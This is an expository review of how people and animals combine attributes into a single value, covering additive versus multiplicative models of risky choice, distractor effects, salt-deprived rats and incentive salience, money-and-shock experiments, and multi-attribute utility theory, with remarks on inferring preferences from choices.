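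Such a correlation can create an effect. The choice between a 90% and an 80% chance of £1 has the same gap in expected value as the choice between a 50% and a 30% chance of 50p, but the gap between the sums is 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, someone who adds picks the better gamble 73% of the time in the first choice and 88% in the second. If the second choice makes up three quarters of the trials with a valuable distractor but only a quarter of those with a poor one, this person will be right 84% of the time when the distractor is valuable and 77% when it is poor, even if they never look at it.

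A researcher who assumes that people choose by expected value will see two choices as equally hard and attribute the difference in how people choose to the distractor, the unavailable third option. This is misspecification, in which a wrong assumption about how people combine prizes with probabilities makes the distractor appear to have an influence it may not have.

### Why the additive model won

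To find out how people chose, Cao and colleagues fitted several models to the choices and response times from the trials without distractors. They then tested each model on choices they had left out of the fitting. A weighted sum of prize and probability predicted those choices better than expected value, with or without divisive normalization. It also did better than expected utility and prospect theory, two multiplicative models that allow for distorted values. On average, people gave 46% of the weight to the prize and 54% to probability.

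Pairs of gambles with the same gap in expected value help to distinguish the additive model from the expected-value model. A 50% chance of 60p has an expected value of 30p. It beats a 40% chance of 50p, worth 20p, on both probability and payoff. An 80% chance of 25p is also worth 20p, but it has a higher probability than the 60p gamble. Someone who compares expected values should find the 60p gamble equally easy to pick in both cases. For someone who adds the probability to the payoff in pounds, the gap is 0.2 in the first case and only 0.05 in the second. People's accuracy did differ between pairs in which one gamble was better on both attributes and pairs in which each gamble had an advantage. The additive model captured this difference, which the expected-value model couldn't.

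### A distractor's position

When Cao and colleagues measured the distractor's value with a sum instead of a product, a valuable distractor slightly reduced accuracy. The evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.024 without correction for multiple tests, and 0.065 when they measured the distractor's value relative to the better gamble.

They found that the distractor's position on each attribute had stronger effects. A distractor slightly worse than one of the gambles made people choose that gamble more often, which psychologists call the attraction effect. A distractor better than the better gamble had the opposite effect.

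In a model called selective integration, a third option can raise or lower the score of a similar option relative to the other one. The model ranks the options on each attribute and reduces the lower-ranked values before adding. Suppose it keeps the highest value in full, halves the middle one and cuts the lowest to a tenth. Gamble A has a prize of 80 and a 40% chance, and gamble B has a prize of 40 and an 80% chance, so both start with a total of 120. Adding a distractor with a prize of 70 and a 30% chance, slightly worse than A, gives A a score of 80 + 20 = 100 and B a score of 4 + 80 = 84. If the distractor instead has a prize of 90 and a 50% chance, slightly better than A, A scores 40 + 4 = 44 and B scores 84.

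Selective integration described the choices with distractors better than the other models Cao and colleagues tried. People whose choices were noisier also tended to reduce the lower values more. The researchers suggest that exaggerating differences this way protects a decision against noise. They think these effects of position may explain the small harm done by valuable distractors, but they haven't ruled out a separate effect of overall value.

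### How far the additive result extends

Cao and colleagues don't claim that people add in every kind of risky choice. They point out that much research supports multiplication, and that additive models can't easily describe the variety of people's attitudes to risk or their choices among gambles with several outcomes. Additive models also need special assumptions to handle losses, like the adder in the section on prizes and chances.

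They conjecture that people multiply when they see numbers and add when they read prizes and chances from abstract visual features. The gambling task of Farashahi and colleagues doesn't fit this well. It showed prizes as colours and chances as coloured shares of a bar, yet the students mostly multiplied. A share of a bar may be easier to read as a probability than an angle is, and the 1.5-second limit may also have encouraged a simpler rule.

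The distractor data also seemed to differ between experiments. Chau and colleagues noted in 2020 that people in three experiments tended to choose the gamble with the larger product of prize and probability. People in three of Gluth's experiments also preferred larger prizes and better odds, but didn't always multiply the two.

### A different mixture for each person

In *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style of integrating choice attributes*, Wong, Bongioanni and colleagues (2024) went back to the same 144 people. They used the same procedures as Cao and colleagues but added a hybrid model (they call it "composite") like the one Farashahi and colleagues used. They estimated the mixing weights only from trials without distractors, to keep the weights independent of any distractor effect.

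The hybrid model was estimated to be the best of the four models for about 88% of people, or 72% when the comparison also included a version of prospect theory. The mean mixing weight was 0.32, so people leaned towards adding on average, as Cao and colleagues had found. But 32 people had a weight of almost zero, and others multiplied much more.

This mixing weight of 0.32 is on a different scale from the students' median of 0.89 in Farashahi and colleagues' gambling task. Wong and colleagues rescaled the prizes to run from 0 to 1, while the students' prizes went up to 4 points. Converting the average settings to a 4-point scale lowers the weight to about 0.15, which is even further from 0.89, so the different units can't explain why the students seemed to multiply more.

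On average across participants, a real distractor had no more effect than an imaginary one. But the effect correlated with the mixing weight at 0.28, or 0.20 without the 32 near-pure adders. Wong and colleagues then split the sample at the mean mixing weight.

| Group | People | Effect of a more valuable distractor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More multiplicative | 71 | +0.105 | 0.001 |
| More additive | 73 | −0.073 | 0.044 |

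The effects in the table are logistic regression coefficients, with the effect of the imaginary distractor subtracted. For someone who would otherwise pick the better gamble 75% of the time, a one-standard-deviation rise in the distractor's value relative to the better gamble raises accuracy to about 77% using the multiplicative group's coefficient, and lowers it to about 74% using the additive group's. These changes are small, and a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people.

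The negative effect in the additive group could also be partly an artefact. The imaginary distractor's value rises with the gap between the two gambles' sums, so adders seem to do better when that value is higher. If seeing three bars on the screen makes adders more careless, this apparent benefit shrinks, and the subtraction gives a negative number even if the distractor's value has no influence. People did respond less to the gap in expected value when a distractor was present (0.49, against 0.64 without one). Still, the negative effect remained when Wong and colleagues replaced expected values with values from the hybrid model, which should remove much of this problem. In three alternative analyses, the effects in the two groups again had opposite signs, although some were not significant on their own.

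### What the reviewers doubted

*eLife* published the reviews alongside Wong and colleagues' preprint, and one reviewer questioned whether a hybrid model's better fit shows that people mix two rules. If neither pure rule describes people well, a model between them may fit better even if people don't mix the rules. People might, for example, multiply but value each extra pound less than the one before.

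Some algebra supports this worry. Write x for the prize, p for the probability, b for the mixing weight and a for the prize's share of the additive part. When b is above zero, the hybrid value is

(1 − b)(ax + (1 − a)p) + bxp = b(x + c)(p + d) − bcd

where c = (1 − b)(1 − a)/b and d = (1 − b)a/b. The last term is the same for every option, so softmax ignores it. Every hybrid chooser therefore behaves exactly like someone who multiplies an inflated prize by an inflated probability. With the average settings, c is about 1.2 and d about 0.9. Such a person would give certainty a weight of 1.9 and impossibility a weight of 0.9, which is a very strange way to multiply, and "partly adding" seems a better description. But with a mixing weight of 0.9, c and d are both below 0.1 if the additive part gives equal weight to prize and probability. That person may be multiplying with only slight distortions.

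The reviewer also objected to using expected value to decide which gamble is better. Someone whose utility is the square root of the prize in pounds values a 50% chance of 60p at 0.39 and an 80% chance of 25p at 0.40. This person prefers the 25p gamble, but the analysis would count that choice as a mistake.

The reviewer also complained that no theory connects the regression to how people choose, or explains why multipliers and adders should react differently to a distractor. The third option's influence also doesn't have to be irrational. Softmax implies that the odds between two options stay fixed whatever the third option is, but the reviewer noted that other standard models with random errors don't. For example, if the errors in each option's value follow a bell curve, a third option can change those odds.

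Another reviewer asked whether colours and angles had pushed people towards adding. The authors replied that many other displays would probably have done the same, because adding is a simple and natural way to combine separate pieces of information. They also said that most participants had still multiplied to some extent.

In a conference abstract, Yan and Fellows similarly propose that the results conflict because a distractor's effect depends on whether people evaluate each attribute separately or the option as a whole.

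### Disrupting multiplication in monkeys

In their own explanation, Wong and colleagues link multiplication and the benefit of a valuable distractor to the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. They link addition and divisive normalization to the parietal cortex, further back. Their main evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex matters for multiplying is a 2021 study by Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues.

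Bongioanni describes the experiment in an article for the University of Oxford. Monkeys chose between patterns of coloured dots. The colour showed the amount of juice, and the number of dots showed the chance of getting it. The monkeys knew some combinations well, but others were new. A monkey might remember how good a familiar pattern is, but it has to work out the value of a new one from the colour and the number.

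The monkeys handled the new combinations quite easily. Brain scans showed that choosing among them involved a circuit in the medial frontal cortex. Activity there followed a grid-like code, similar to the one the brain uses for physical location, as if each combination had a place on a map with colour on one axis and number on the other.

The researchers then disrupted this region with ultrasound, which can alter brain activity for an hour or two without surgery. The animals behaved as if they could no longer combine the features of a new option into a single value. Cao and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a multiplicative to an additive strategy, and report that disrupting a nearby region further back and lower down didn't cause it.

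This is stronger evidence than a correlation across people, because the researchers changed the brain activity and the choices changed with it. It suggests that adding and multiplying depend at least partly on different processes, although an additive formula can also describe a monkey that compares options one attribute at a time. The division between brain regions may be less clear in people. Cao and colleagues cite the slot-machine experiment by Rouault and colleagues, in which a nearby part of the human frontal cortex seemed to add beliefs and normalized prizes.

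### People who think about different outcomes

People can also differ in how much weight they give each attribute. In *Heuristics in risky decision-making relate to preferential representation of information*, Russek, Moran and colleagues (2024) studied whether this depends on which outcomes come to mind. Participants could accept a gamble with two possible outcomes or reject it for a set number of points. They saw the points first, then a picture they had learned to associate with particular odds.

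The researchers described the choices with a sum of two comparisons: the chance of the better outcome minus the chance of the worse one, and the midpoint between the gamble's two outcomes minus the safe amount. Suppose a gamble offers a 20% chance of 75 points and otherwise nothing, and the safe amount is 20 points. The first comparison gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which favours rejecting the gamble, and the second gives 37.5 − 20 = 17.5, which favours accepting it. So people who rely on different comparisons make different choices, although the expected value of 15 points favours rejecting the gamble.

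The researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by 19 people's brains as they did the task. They had trained a program to recognize the pattern of activity when each person looked at the picture for each outcome. In the half second after the odds appeared, people who relied more on probability tended to reactivate the pattern for the more likely outcome, and those who relied more on points tended to reactivate the one for the outcome with more points at stake.

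In a second experiment, 88 people sometimes had to report the direction of an arrow on one of the outcome pictures instead of choosing. The researchers reasoned that people would respond faster if they were already thinking about that outcome. The results were in the same direction, but the correlations were only about 0.2 in size. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show that thinking about an outcome causes people to give it more weight. They planned to scan 30 people but stopped early because of the pandemic.

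They chose their model because it fitted the choices more simply than the alternatives and they could estimate its parameters more reliably. They do not strongly claim that people add rather than multiply. The study is therefore better evidence that people differ in how they weigh probability and reward than that they differ in the rule they use to combine them.

### Fitting one rule to everyone

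An observer who pools many people's choices can reach a conclusion that is true of none of them. Suppose half of a group adds pounds to probability and the other half multiplies them. Everyone chooses between a 20% chance of 90p and a 50% chance of 50p. The adders score these at 1.1 and 1.0 and take the 90p gamble. The multipliers score them at 18p and 25p and take the 50p gamble. If nobody makes mistakes, each gamble gets half of the choices. An observer who fits one softmax rule to the whole group will conclude that people find the two gambles equally good and choose between them at random.

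Knowing the average mixing weight isn't enough to choose correctly for each person. With a weight of 0.32, and equal weights on prize and probability in the additive part, the 90p gamble scores about 0.43 and the other about 0.42. A machine that used this average to choose for everyone would buy the 90p gamble, which is the wrong one for anyone who multiplies prize by probability.

The observer can instead estimate a mixing weight for each person, as Wong and colleagues did. They used 150 choices per person, all between gambles whose prizes and odds the original experimenters had set. Even then, a weight of 0.32 could mean that the person blends the rules in every choice, or that they add on some occasions and multiply on others. Wong and colleagues leave this open. Someone who blends the rules should keep making the same choice between two gambles, apart from random mistakes, while someone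 who switches may choose differently the next day without any change in what they want.

A person's mixing weight may also change between situations. The ultrasound changed how the same monkeys chose within a single session, and people seem to rely more on adding when they have to learn the odds. An observer who estimates someone's mixing weight from gambles with stated odds, then watches that person choose when the odds must be learned from experience, could mistake a shift toward adding for a change in preferences.

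The study by Russek and colleagues raises a similar problem for the weights on prizes and probability. Someone who keeps accepting gambles they will probably lose may enjoy risk, or may be picturing the big prize and giving little thought to the likelier outcome. Both kinds of people could make the same choices, but perhaps only the second would want a machine to remind them of the odds.

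## Rats deprived of salt: bodily need as a multiplier

An option's value can also depend on the state of the chooser's body. A meal is worth more to someone who hasn't eaten all day. Experiments on rats show that a strong enough need can even make something disgusting attractive. The simplest model, which multiplies the value of the food by the strength of the need, can't explain this, because multiplying a negative value by a positive number never makes it positive.

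### A cue for very salty water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came with a different sound and a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever was followed by no liquid. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did, but the rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

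After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never experienced a shortage. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats had not tasted salt since the injections, but they approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

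The rats' interest in the sugar lever didn't measurably change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a metal lever as something to nibble. But that wouldn't explain why they began to nibble the salt lever only when they lacked salt.

The researchers also filmed the rats' faces. Over 80% of the rats reacted to the salt lever with the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show for pleasant tastes. When the rats received the salty water itself later that day, these reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. The lever lost much of its attraction once the rats' sodium levels returned to normal, although they hadn't tasted the extreme solution again in the meantime, only a weaker one.

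*Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) had already reported a similar change in rats' brains. The experiment used tones instead of levers and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. At normal sodium levels, these neurons fired strongly at the tone for sugar but not at the tone for salt. When the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state. Because a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, the recordings don't show whether the salt tone's value rose from below zero or from zero. The lever experiment is clearer evidence, because the rats first avoided one lever and then approached it.

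### When rats have to taste first

Rats don't always adjust this quickly. In experiments by Dickinson and Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and later acquired an aversion to it. They kept pressing as before until they tasted the sugar water again. Robinson and Berridge describe similar failures in which newly salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had retasted it. A forum post, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, calls the two kinds of result "seemingly-contradictory".

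Robinson and Berridge think the cue explains the difference. A rat deciding whether to work for salt relies on memory, and it remembers salt as unpleasant. A distinctive cue brings back the taste itself, which the brain can re-evaluate in its current state. In support, they cite older experiments in which salt-deprived rats immediately drank an almond or banana solution that researchers had once paired with salt.

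If this explanation is right, an observer could infer opposite preferences from the same rat on the same day. The rat would seem to want salt if the observer watched it approach a cue, but not if the observer watched whether it would work for salt.

### A product for some changes and a sum for others

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, tried to describe such changes mathematically. Incentive salience is the pull that makes a cue attractive. The researchers also call it "wanting", and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. They write r for the reward that an animal has learned to expect and κ (kappa) for its current need. Need is 1 if the animal is in the same state as when it learned, more than 1 if the need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if it has shrunk. They then offer two rules:

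value = κ × r, if the value keeps its sign

value = r + log κ, if the value changes sign

Suppose the salt lever has a learned reward of −1, and need rises from 1 to 3. If value is reward times need, it falls from −1 to −3, so the rats should have avoided the lever even more. If value is reward plus the log of need, it rises from −1 to −1 + ln 3, or about 0.1, so the lever becomes slightly attractive.

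Multiplying works better for rewards that were always pleasant. In another experiment, rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Amphetamine made neurons in the ventral pallidum respond more strongly to the second cue, but not to the sugar itself. In the full model, a cue's value also includes the discounted value of what comes later, and need multiplies only the immediate reward. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the drug raises need to 3, the first cue is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 3. The drug therefore boosts only the second cue in the model, as the researchers found in the rats.

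Zhang and colleagues also considered using a negative multiplier to change the sign of values, but rejected it because it would reverse the order of the options. Suppose three salt solutions are worth −0.5, −1 and −2. Multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. If the need is 8, adding its natural logarithm, about 2.1, gives 1.6, 1.1 and 0.1, so the mildest solution remains the best. They argue that adding is more realistic, since the best of a group often remains the best when the whole group becomes pleasant or unpleasant.

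But with two rules, a researcher has to know whether the value will change sign before choosing between them, and the model ought to predict that.

The sum also raises every cue it applies to by the same amount. If it applied to the lever that predicted nothing, a need of 3 would raise that lever's value from 0 to 1.1, but the rats ignored that lever. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a rule that salt hunger affects only cues for salt. Even with this rule, a cue for water with a trace of salt would gain as much as a cue for water saltier than the sea. Multiplying makes the rule unnecessary, because any need times zero is zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as an incremental step, not a finished theory.

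### Two attributes with separate needs

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, propose a way to avoid switching rules. They describe the earlier model as multiplying for pleasant stimuli and adding for unpleasant ones, which is slightly inaccurate, since Zhang and colleagues also use the product for something unpleasant that gets worse. Their main idea is that salty water has more than one attribute. It supplies sodium, but a strong solution can also leave too much sodium in the blood, a condition called hypernatremia. Each attribute has its own need:

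value = need for salt × salt supplied + need to avoid excess × harm from excess

In the example, a moderate salt solution scores 0.5 for supplying salt and 0 for harm, while a strong one scores 1 for supplying salt and −1 for harm. The need for salt changes, but the need to avoid excess stays at 2.

| Need for salt | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
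| 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The strong solution becomes attractive at a need of 3, but the moderate one is better at all three levels. Smith and Read call their model multiplicative, but it multiplies only within each attribute and adds across attributes, much as expected utility multiplies within each outcome and adds across outcomes.

They extend the formula by multiplying each term by the strength of its cue. If the need for salt is 3 and there is a cue only for the strong solution, the moderate one scores 0 and the strong one scores 1, so the rat goes for the strong one. Adding a term for sugar, with its own need, explains why salt hunger didn't change the rats' interest in the sugar lever.

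The argument involves four hypotheses:

1. The rat remembers the taste that followed the cue and can imagine tasting it again in its current state.
2. The rat represents several attributes of the solution separately.
3. Different bodily needs affect the values of different attributes.
4. The brain evaluates the attractive and the repulsive side of the solution in separate systems.

Smith and Read believe all four, but the result requires only imagined tasting and either separate attributes with separate needs, or separate systems for attraction and repulsion.

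They illustrate the separate systems with another set of numbers, in which losses count double. When the need for salt is 0.1, the moderate solution scores −0.3 and the strong one −3.8. The scores rise to 0.6 and −2 at a need of 1, and to 2.6 and 2 at a need of 3. Both solutions are therefore unpleasant to a rat that needs little salt, even though its need is never negative. But the formula is still a sum of two products, so choices alone can't show whether the rat has two evaluation systems or one system that handles two attributes.

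The later published version, *Modeling incentive salience in Pavlovian learning more parsimoniously* (2022), calls the model "multi-attribute incentive salience" and compares it with the model of Zhang and colleagues on two datasets. Both models predicted the outcomes equally well, so the case for the new one is that it uses a single rule and fits with other knowledge about the brain.

### Explaining the reversal with a single need

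Another model produces a similar pattern from one bodily need. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, define motivation as the desired level of a resource minus its current level. Motivation for salt is positive when an animal has too little and negative when it has too much. The usefulness of a dose of salt is roughly motivation × amount. Since the amount is always positive, the value of the salt changes sign when the motivation does. A single product can therefore describe a change from disgust to desire.

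This product alone would still reverse the order of the solutions. If the moderate solution contains 2 units of salt and the strong one contains 5, they score −2 and −5 at a motivation of −1, but 6 and 15 at a motivation of 3. However, van Swieten and Bogacz use the product only as an approximation. In their underlying theory, an animal's condition gets worse with the square of its distance from the ideal, which gives

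utility = motivation × amount − amount² ÷ 2

The second term accounts for overshooting. At a motivation of 0, the moderate solution scores −2 and the strong one scores −12.5. At a motivation of 3, they score 6 − 2 = 4 and 15 − 12.5 = 2.5. As motivation rises, the strong solution goes from repulsive to attractive but remains worse than the moderate one, as in Smith and Read's table. A rat could therefore behave this way without keeping track of two attributes, because a strong solution gives it more salt than it needs.

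It is less clear how the brain applies the need. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss recordings by Cone and colleagues from rats that had learned a salt cue at normal sodium levels and then became short of salt. The rats' dopamine neurons, which respond to rewards and to cues that predict them, reacted to the salt but not to the cue. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine immediately makes such a cue attractive. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' responses to salt depend on sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in motivation, didn't change salt appetite. These findings don't change the behavioural evidence, but they weaken the case for identifying κ with dopamine activity.

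### What would test the two-attribute model

Smith and Read chose their numbers to reproduce known results. With these numbers, the strong solution is attractive but worse than the moderate one whenever the need for salt is between 2 and 4. A range like this exists for any numbers, as long as both solutions supply salt, the strong one supplies more, and only the strong one does harm. So the pattern doesn't depend on their exact numbers, which also makes reproducing it a weak test of the model.

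Above a need of 4, the model predicts that rats will prefer the strong solution. Smith and Read admit that the data show no such reversal, and suggest that no living animal could need salt that badly. Nobody has measured the rats' need on the scale the model uses, so it is hard to tell whether this explanation is right.

The salt-cue experiments also did not compare cues for different strengths of salt. Smith and Read write that salt-deprived rats still prefer the moderate solution, but Robinson and Berridge trained a cue for only one strength, as did Tindell and colleagues. These experiments show that a cue for very salty water can become attractive, but not how rats would rank it against a cue for moderately salty water.

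A better test would train rats on a separate cue for each solution, deprive them of salt to different degrees, and let them choose between the cues before tasting anything. In Zhang and colleagues' sum, greater need raises both values equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If rats choose by the softmax rule with a constant temperature, they should pick the moderate cue at the same rate at every level of need. In Smith and Read's example, the gap shrinks from 1.5 at a need of 1 to 0.5 at a need of 3. With a temperature of 1, the moderate cue's share of choices should fall from 82% to 62%.

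That result would favour Smith and Read's model over Zhang and colleagues', but it wouldn't rule out van Swieten and Bogacz's single-need model, in which overshooting also matters less as the shortage grows. Changing a second need might distinguish Smith and Read's model from the single-need one. Smith and Read suggest that the drawback of the strong solution could be dehydration instead of hypernatremia. If so, making salt-deprived rats thirsty should make the strong cue less attractive to them but hardly affect the moderate one. For instance, doubling the weight on the drawback from 2 to 4 would lower the strong solution's score from 1 to −1 at a salt need of 3, while the moderate one would stay at 1.5. A model with only a need for sodium predicts no change. Researchers could make the test stricter by estimating the weights from some combinations of thirst and salt hunger, then predicting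 the rats' choices in the others.

### Inferring preferences across bodily states

Suppose an observer has watched two rats only at a salt need of 1. For the first rat, as in Smith and Read's example, strong salt water has a benefit of 1 and a weighted harm of −2. For the second, it has no benefit and a weighted harm of −1. Both rats value it at −1 and avoid it equally, so watching more choices in the same state won't reveal any difference. At a need of 3, the first rat values the water at 1, while the second still values it at −1. An observer who assumed that preferences were fixed would keep the salt water from the first rat even when the rat wanted it.

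Watching the first rat in both states would help only if the observer knew how much its need had grown. The value it places on the salt water rises by 2 as its need rises by 2, so the benefit is 1 per unit of need and the harm is −2. An observer who thought the need had risen only from 1 to 2 would infer a benefit of 2 per unit of need and a harm of −3. Misjudging the rat's need therefore leads to wrong conclusions about its values, just as misjudging a gambler's beliefs about the odds leads to wrong conclusions about the gambler's values.

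One response is to treat the same thing in two bodily states as two different options. A machine could give one utility to a sugary drink for a person with normal blood sugar, and another to the same drink when their blood sugar is dangerously low. This removes the apparent inconsistency, but if the machine only has records of the person refusing sugary drinks, it can't infer the second utility from their choices and would need information about how bodies work. Robinson and Berridge expected their rats to want the salt lever because they knew what a sodium shortage does, even though the rats had never chosen salt. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to treat most values as means to other values could use this kind of knowledge, since salt is a means of keeping sodium at a healthy level.

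An observer who could predict what someone would want in every state would still have to decide which state's preferences to act on. This is easy for a salt-deprived rat, because it needs the salt, but harder in cases of addiction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated drug use can raise κ for drug cues, so that a person intensely wants a drug without expecting to enjoy it. The salt experiments are weak evidence for this, because the rats' liking for salt rose along with their wanting. The amphetamine experiment is more relevant, because the drug strengthened the response to a cue without making the sugar more pleasant.

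A high κ in the formula κ × r can represent either a need or a craving, but the timing of the behaviour may help an observer tell which it is. In related experiments, amphetamine made rats press a lever harder for sugar while a sugar cue was present, and the extra pressing faded when the cue disappeared, even though the drug was still active. Someone who watched only while the cue was present would have overestimated how much the rats wanted sugar the rest of the time.

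## Money together with pain: several goods and costs in one outcome

The salty water in the last section had a benefit and a drawback, and Smith and Read's model added the two. Many outcomes mix good and bad in this way, such as a well-paid job with a long commute. An uncertain prize is different, because the chance of winning has no value without the prize, while a commute is unpleasant even without pay. Talmi and Pine (2012) make this distinction in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, where they do not count risk and delay as true costs.

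Adding the values of the parts is therefore a natural first guess for mixed outcomes. If values add, an extra £1,000 a year adds as much value to the job with the long commute as to a job close to home. Experiments with money and electric shocks have tested this kind of claim.

### Money and electric shocks

In *How Humans Integrate the Prospects of Pain and Reward during Choice*, Talmi, Dayan and colleagues (2009) gave people choices that always combined money with a sensation. Each participant first picked the strongest shock they could tolerate without distress. They then learned that one face on a screen led to the shock 75% of the time and another led to it 25% of the time. Two other faces led to a barely noticeable touch with the same probabilities.

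In the main part, each trial showed either the two shock faces or the two touch faces, with a gain or loss of up to 57p, or no money. Participants gained or lost the money only if they received the shock or touch. Someone who saw a 40p gain with the shock faces was choosing between a 75% and a 25% chance of getting both the 40p and the shock. They should pick the 75% face if they think the 40p is worth the shock, and the 25% face otherwise.

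The researchers compared two models of a package that includes a shock:

additive: value = money − cost of the shock

interactive: value = money − cost of the shock − d × money

In the interactive model, pain makes people respond less to money because it takes away a share, d, of the money's value. Suppose the shock costs 20p in the additive model, while in the interactive model it costs 10p and d is 0.5. Both models put the break-even point at 20p, but a package of the shock and 30p is worth 10p in the additive model and only 5p in the interactive one. One face is 50 percentage points more likely than the other to deliver the package, so its expected value is 5p higher in the additive model and 2.5p higher in the interactive one. With a softmax temperature of 5, people would choose that face 73% of the time in the additive model and 62% in the interactive one.

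The additive and interactive models both described the choices of the 18 people in the analysis much better than a model that ignored pain. Their Bayesian information criterion scores were 3,851 and 3,841, compared with 4,128 for the model without pain (lower is better). Eleven people responded less to money when they expected a shock. For the other seven, pain only raised the amount of money they wanted.

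The response to money could also be weaker because pain makes people choose more erratically. Talmi and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which the value people put on avoiding the shock varies from trial to trial, and it did worse than either model (3,878). But suppose someone values every penny in full, values avoiding the shock at 20p, and has a temperature of 10 instead of 5 when expecting a shock. They too would pick the likelier face 62% of the time at 30p. With only one strength of shock, this explanation and the interactive model can give identical predictions for every amount of money, so an observer may be unable to tell from the choices whether money is worth less to someone in pain.

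### Five strengths of shock

Park, Kahnt and colleagues (2011), in *Neurobiology of Value Integration*, used five strengths of shock, spaced evenly by how unpleasant each participant found them. In each trial, each of the 24 men accepted or rejected an offer of 1 to 99 cents paired with one of the shocks. The researchers fitted their models to three quarters of the trials and tested them on the remaining quarter.

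Adding an interaction between money and pain improved the predictions of linear models, in which each extra cent or step of pain counted the same. Models with curved values did better overall, and adding an interaction to them made no significant difference.

Some arithmetic shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose a man's value for an offer is

money − 5 × pain − 0.1 × money × pain

with pain running from 1 to 5. He breaks even at about 6, 13, 21, 33 and 50 cents for the five shocks. A second man simply adds, but strong shocks bother him disproportionately, so they cost him 6, 13, 21, 33 and 50 cents. If neither makes mistakes, they accept and reject the same offers. Only the pattern of their mistakes can distinguish them, and mistakes are also what made the first experiment ambiguous.

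Both experiments tested how pain changes the value of money. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* (2017) examined the opposite influence, that of money on pain. People who accepted a painful stimulus to get a reward felt it as less intense, and people who gave up the reward to avoid the stimulus felt it as more intense. The effects were stronger in those who valued money more relative to pain. So a measurement of how much a shock hurts on its own may be wrong for the same shock when money is attached.

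### Other rules for costs and benefits

Talmi and Pine compare several rules that researchers have proposed. They check whether a cost with no reward has a negative value under each rule, and whether a cost changes how much extra reward matters. In the table, r is the reward, c is the cost and U is the utility of each.

| Rule | Value | Cost with no reward | Extra reward when there is a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
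| Sum | U(r) − U(c) | Negative | Matters as much |
| Ratio | U(r) ÷ U(c) | Zero | Matters less as the cost grows |
| Discount | U(r) ÷ (1 + k × U(c)) | Zero | Matters less |
| Shifted starting point | U(r − c) | Negative | Matters more |
| Sum plus a product | Weighted sum, plus or minus U(r) × U(c) | Negative | Matters more or less |

Talmi and Pine illustrate the shifted starting point with Thea, an imaginary person who considers $5 fair pay for mowing a lawn, so the first $5 only brings her back to zero. Suppose her utility is the square root of what she gains. Getting $10 instead of $5 as a gift raises her utility by 0.93, from 2.24 to 3.16. As pay for mowing, the same extra $5 raises it by 2.24, from 0 to 2.24.

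No single rule fits best in every experiment. The sum fitted starlings' choices between walking and flying for food better than the ratio did. In another experiment, people waited or made a physical effort to see erotic images more clearly, and the discount rule fitted their choices well. But every option in that experiment included some reward, so it didn't test the rule's odd implication that pain with no reward has a value of zero, the same as no pain at all.

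### When a sum is the right form

Economists and decision analysts have worked out what a person's preferences must be like for adding values to be correct. Much of the theory comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who published a book on it in 1976. Keeney had already set out several of the ideas in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1971), a paper based on a thesis that Raiffa supervised.

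Consider a holiday on which the weather and the beach can each be good or bad, and two fair coins that decide it:

- The first coin gives good weather at a good beach on heads, and bad weather at a bad beach on tails.
- The second coin gives good weather at a bad beach on heads, and bad weather at a good beach on tails.

Both coins give a 50% chance of good weather and a 50% chance of a good beach. Someone whose utility is a sum must be indifferent between them, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the chance of each good, not on which goods occur together. Conversely, if a person is indifferent between the coins in every such pair, a property called additive independence, then a sum represents their preferences.

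Many people would not be indifferent, since a good beach is of little use in the rain. A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that preferences among gambles on the weather stay the same whatever the beach, and the other way round. The utility function then has the form

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ score the weather and the beach from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The slides *Multi-attribute Utility Functions* describe a way to measure the weights. To find k₁, an analyst offers good weather at a bad beach for certain, or a gamble between the best and the worst holiday. The chance of the best holiday that makes the person indifferent is k₁. The constant k then makes the best holiday score exactly 1.

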